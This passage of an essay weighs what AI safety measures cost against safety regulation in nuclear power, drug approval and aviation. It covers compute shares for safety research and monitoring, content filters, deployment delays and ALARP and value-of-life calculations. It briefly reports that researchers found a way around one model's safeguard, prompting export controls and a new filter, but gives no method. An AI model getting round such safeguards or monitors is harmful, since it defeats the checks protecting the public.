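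The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the computing. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, paying customers accounted for no more than 27% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan concludes that a company in this position should slow its capability research, though the research share could be below 64% because the 73% includes free users. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, went further, telling Mills that the top companies should not use their enormous computing power to improve their models.

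Gan's result follows largely from its assumptions about risk. The model's estimate of how well safety research works comes from a judgement that pausing for a year at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If the danger continues at full strength after the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe stays above 99% even when the company moves nearly 10% of its computing from customers to safety research. The model also includes only one company and uses a 12-month limit on delays in place of a rival.

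The model is more useful for comparing how much customers lose from the same amount of safety research, which depends on when a company does the research and what it gives up to do it. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026, while the best of the customer-funded plans starts by giving safety more than a third of *all* computing. The model counts only research as safety work, so monitoring would add to that share.

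### What safeguards save

Some of these costs help protect against larger ones. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face breach. At OpenAI's monitoring rate of 20% of inference cost, the same money would have paid to monitor $20 million to $75 million of inference.

Even the $15 million estimate is small for a company of this size. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, or about $61 million a day, so $15 million is about six hours of that spending. The cost of the investigation alone would therefore not justify monitoring everything. The case for monitoring depends more on the other losses a breach can cause, such as delayed research, harm to other companies and legal claims.

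Safeguards can also make a sale possible. Anthropic was not willing to offer a model with Mythos's hacking ability to everyone without filters, so the realistic alternative to Fable 5 in June was a model for a few approved organisations. The filters therefore gave the public a better model than it would otherwise have had, and Anthropic many more customers. They were still a disadvantage compared with selling Mythos 5 unfiltered to everyone, which would matter commercially if a rival released an equally capable model with fewer restrictions.

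On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases.

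Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new filter also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If so, the new filter may have done little to reduce the danger to the public. It still benefited Anthropic by helping to get the model back on sale.

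### Which costs are falling

A safeguard's drawbacks can shrink quickly once a company starts to refine it. The weapons filters' share of inference computing fell from about 24% to about 1% in a year, and Fable 5's biology filters improved greatly in two months. Anthropic has also reduced the loss of privacy for customers. It let eligible businesses use Fable 5.1 without having their prompts stored, and developed a system that would keep the data needed for safety checks on the customer's own cloud storage.

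Safeguards can become more burdensome again when models gain new abilities. In January 2026, Anthropic described precise weapons filters that needed little computing. Five months later, it launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked nearly all biology requests, because the new model could do more. OpenAI's 20% figure is a first estimate for a new system, so there is no trend yet. The figure may fall as engineers find checks that need less computing, but OpenAI also plans to use monitoring in products based on Astra, which could increase total computing use even if each check needs less.

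Of the three, delay shows the least sign of falling. In September, Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved US organisations. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities before widening access for defenders.

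## What safety costs in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

The older industries openly treat safety as a cost. British law lets companies stop adding precautions when the expense becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and US agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death. Economists have tried to measure how much safety rules add to the price of a reactor and how many useful drugs they keep from patients. Some of these costs are large, though it is hard to separate them from the cost of bad management. Boeing's experience with the 737 MAX shows that skipping safety work can cost far more than doing it.

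### How much to spend on a precaution

British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard engineers usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949 in Edwards v National Coal Board, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The court told owners to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An owner may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so a precaution is still compulsory when its burden only somewhat exceeds its benefit.

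The courts have never said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. HSE judges each case separately, but has rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant. To protect workers, a company may have to spend up to three times the value of the benefit. For the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives an example. A chemical plant with 25 years of life left has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. The benefit of eliminating the deaths is

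$$20 \times £1{,}336{,}800 \times 10^{-5} \times 25 = £6{,}684$$

The injuries follow the same formula. All values are from 2003.

| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |

The total is £9,283. Because the explosion would be so severe, HSE would multiply this by up to about ten, so the company might have to spend as much as £93,000 to eliminate the risk. It could probably refuse to buy a £500,000 protection system.

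The limit is only £93,000 for preventing a disaster that would kill 20 people because the disaster is very unlikely. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the limit would be £9.3 million. Because the limit depends almost entirely on the estimated probability, HSE expects companies to test how much their conclusions change with different inputs. It also doesn't let them use such a calculation to avoid established good practice or to justify an intolerable risk.

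American officials use the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts at $14.2 million for 2025. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. A rule expected to prevent ten deaths is then worth up to $142 million. Officials normally compare that benefit directly with the rule's cost, without a British-style multiplier.

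### Why nuclear plants became so expensive

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that safety rules made too expensive. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of American data and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. For three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant cost less to build than any of the later ones.

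Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase in the cost of one standard nuclear plant between 1976 and 1987, according to a breakdown of that cost into 61 items. Safety rules were partly responsible. A government cost database lists the rapid spread of new regulations, designs that kept changing to meet them and the resulting rework as causes. But skilled workers were also unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, worked in overcrowded areas or had to wait for other crews.

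Eash-Gates and colleagues then modelled the containment building in more detail. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the rise to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site, about 30% to research and development, and most of the rest to workers becoming less productive for other reasons.

Safety may have caused more than 30% of the increase. The research category includes a new cooling design that depends less on operators in an emergency and needs a much thicker steel shell. If all of that category counted as safety, the share would be about 60%. Regulation may also have indirectly caused some of the lost productivity. But the direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4% of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987, and neither the 30% nor the 60% necessarily applies to the rest of the plant.

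Other countries offer a rough comparison. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built. Costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of the three worked. In South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs the reactors, costs fell.

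Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, called the original study unreliable. They pointed out that the Korean figures came from the utility and were not independently audited, and that costs rose in the other six countries from the 1970s onwards. They agreed that the Three Mile Island accident raised costs through regulation, but noted that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before it.

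Their main objection was that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. They estimated that interest added €23 billion, or 28%, to the French reactors' €83 billion construction cost. A safety rule that delays a half-built reactor can therefore be expensive even if the change it requires is cheap. Such a delay is the nuclear equivalent of Jan Leike's time-to-deployment tax.

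The seven-country data do not measure how strict each country's rules were, so they cannot separate the effect of safety rules on cost from other effects. They do suggest that reactor costs need not rise as fast as they did in America. Stable rules and an experienced builder probably explain part of the difference.

### Attempts to make nuclear safety cheaper

The British and American governments now think their nuclear rules demand too much. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, advised the British prime minister that regulators often make costly decisions out of proportion to the risk. One example is a target for the radiation dose that a nuclear site may give a member of the public. It starts from a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death and assumes a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the unit of dose:

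$$\frac{10^{-6}}{0.05} = 2 \times 10^{-5}\ \text{sieverts} = 0.02\ \text{millisieverts}$$

Officially, nuclear inspectors need not press for radiation doses below about a quarter of what a passenger receives on a transatlantic flight, but Fingleton found that companies and regulators treat that level as a goal. The designers of one proposed reactor added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by the equivalent of a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Fingleton partly blames the companies, which often find it easier to add a precaution than to argue with the regulator.

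Fingleton wanted to replace the test of gross disproportion with one of simple proportion. The UK government instead promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms rest on assumption and play down safety risks. Fingleton's cases show waste, but he selected them to make a point, and they do not establish how much of the total cost is waste.

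In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise all its regulations within 18 months (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). A new optional licensing route followed in March 2026. It makes probabilistic risk assessment central and drops the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). In July, the NRC (2026) proposed dropping that principle from all its radiation rules while keeping the dose limits, arguing that the principle can add costs "without a measurable safety benefit". The final rule is planned for February 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

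Under the proposal, companies could decide whether a protective measure is worthwhile by comparing its cost with a value for the radiation it prevents. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) gives an example value of $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars. A person-rem is a dose of 10 millisieverts to one person. At Fingleton's 5% per sievert, it carries a 0.05% risk of fatal cancer, so the NRC would be paying

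$$\frac{\$5{,}200}{0.0005} = \$10.4\ \text{million}$$

per death prevented. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2014 was $9.4 million. The proposal would therefore price protection at about the same level as transport safety, which is a defensible choice, although a British regulator could ask for several times more.

Other changes are meant to speed up licensing. In October 2026, the NRC let companies reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors. In November, it set deadlines for disputed licence applications, usually as part of an 18-month schedule for the most complex ones, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The agency has also been losing staff. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell says that interns and fellows will replace the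 agency's most experienced people. It is too early to know whether the changes will make reactors cheaper or less safe, and with so few new reactors, the effect on safety may take decades to measure.

### Drugs that arrive late or never

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 paper *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* found that the number of new drugs per year fell by more than half after the law. Peltzman judged the quality of earlier drugs by their sales, reasoning that doctors would have stopped prescribing drugs they found useless. He saw little sign of this, so he concluded that the law mainly kept out good drugs. He estimated that consumers' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on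 their drug spending.

Later evidence weakened both steps. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not adopt the same requirement. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. Something other than the American law was therefore making drugs harder to discover, although the law may still have doubled the cost of finding one. The US Food and Drug Administration also reviewed about 3,400 products it had approved before 1962 and judged nearly a third ineffective, so doctors had evidently learned less from experience than Peltzman assumed.

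Peltzman's basic point holds despite these objections. Patients harmed when a regulator rejects or delays a good drug may never know it, whereas those harmed by a bad drug it approved can later be counted. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat tried to balance the two errors in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* By convention, a trial has at most a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look effective. They calculated what this chance should be for different diseases, given the harm each disease does and the harm a useless drug would add.

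For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best limit was roughly 24 to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was 1.2 to 1.5%. By this calculation, the same standard is about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and almost two times too lax for prostate cancer. The exact numbers depend on the estimates of harm, but a single standard for every use is unlikely to be right. AI safeguards that treat a biologist and an anonymous stranger alike have the same problem.

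### What the grounding cost Boeing

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, after its second crash, and the FAA did not let it fly again for 20 months. In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation and concessions to airlines. The rest came from slower and more expensive production. The estimate did not include lost orders. Boeing also agreed to pay $500 million into a fund for the victims' families in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department.

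The missing safety work would have cost much less than the grounding. Boeing's analysts never simulated the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS. The simulation would have cost comparatively little, but acting on the results might have been expensive. A congressional committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. If Boeing had paid that on all of the roughly 5,000 aircraft it had on order, the bill would have been $5 billion, just over a quarter of what the grounding cost.

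This comparison relies on hindsight. Before the crashes, a $5 billion precaution would have paid for itself only if it removed at least a 27% chance of an $18.6 billion loss. But Boeing had a cheaper option, since the aircraft already had two sensors and the software could have compared their readings, as it now does. If that change had cost $100 million, it would have been worth making to remove just over a 0.5% chance of the same loss.

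The size of the loss also depended on the regulators. The Department of Transportation valued a life at $10.9 million for 2019, which puts the 346 deaths at about $3.8 billion, a fifth of Boeing's estimate of its loss. Boeing lost so much mainly because airlines could not fly the aircraft and it could not deliver new ones. If the FAA and its counterparts had let the MAX keep flying while Boeing fixed it, the same design error would have cost Boeing far less.

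### How AI companies' position differs

Competitors in these industries have to follow the same rules. Airbus and Boeing must meet the same limits to sell an airliner in the United States, so neither gains by ignoring them. At the end of 2026, this is only partly true of AI. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it sets no numerical limit and does not require approval before release. As Khlaaf and Myers West point out, society has not agreed on a tolerable level of risk for AI. Each company therefore still chooses its own thresholds, and a careful company can lose customers to competitors that take less care.

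Common rules would not remove the cost altogether. All American reactor builders had to follow the NRC's rules, but their customers could buy gas turbines instead. An AI rule that covered only some countries, or only models that run on the developer's own computers, would similarly let customers switch to models it didn't cover.

Companies in the older industries also have to pay for part of the harm they cause. Boeing paid airlines and families, and patients can sue drug makers. US law limits what a nuclear operator must pay after an accident. AI companies face some of the same pressure. They can be sued, and Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days after the US government restricted it. But if someone used a model to make a virus, the damage could be far more than any company could pay for, and it might be impossible to trace to a particular model.

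AI differs most from these fields in how well anyone can estimate what a precaution achieves. HSE can value removing the risk of an explosion at £93,000 because someone has calculated how often the plant will explode. AI companies have good figures for what precautions cost, such as 1% extra computing for a filter or 20% for monitoring. They or their customers could also estimate the benefit for narrow uses. A hospital, for example, can count the wrong doses that a checking program catches. They have no comparable estimate for catastrophes.

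Suppose that a monitoring system costs $100 million a year and might prevent an accident that would kill 1,000 people. At $14.2 million per life, the accident would be a loss of $14.2 billion, so the system is worth buying if it reduces the yearly chance of the accident by at least

$$\frac{\$100\ \text{million}}{\$14.2\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.7\%$$

At Britain's highest factor, ten, a reduction of 0.07 percentage points would be enough. No test can currently show whether monitoring reduces the chance of such an accident by 1 percentage point or by 0.01. Researchers also disagree about how large the risk is without monitoring.
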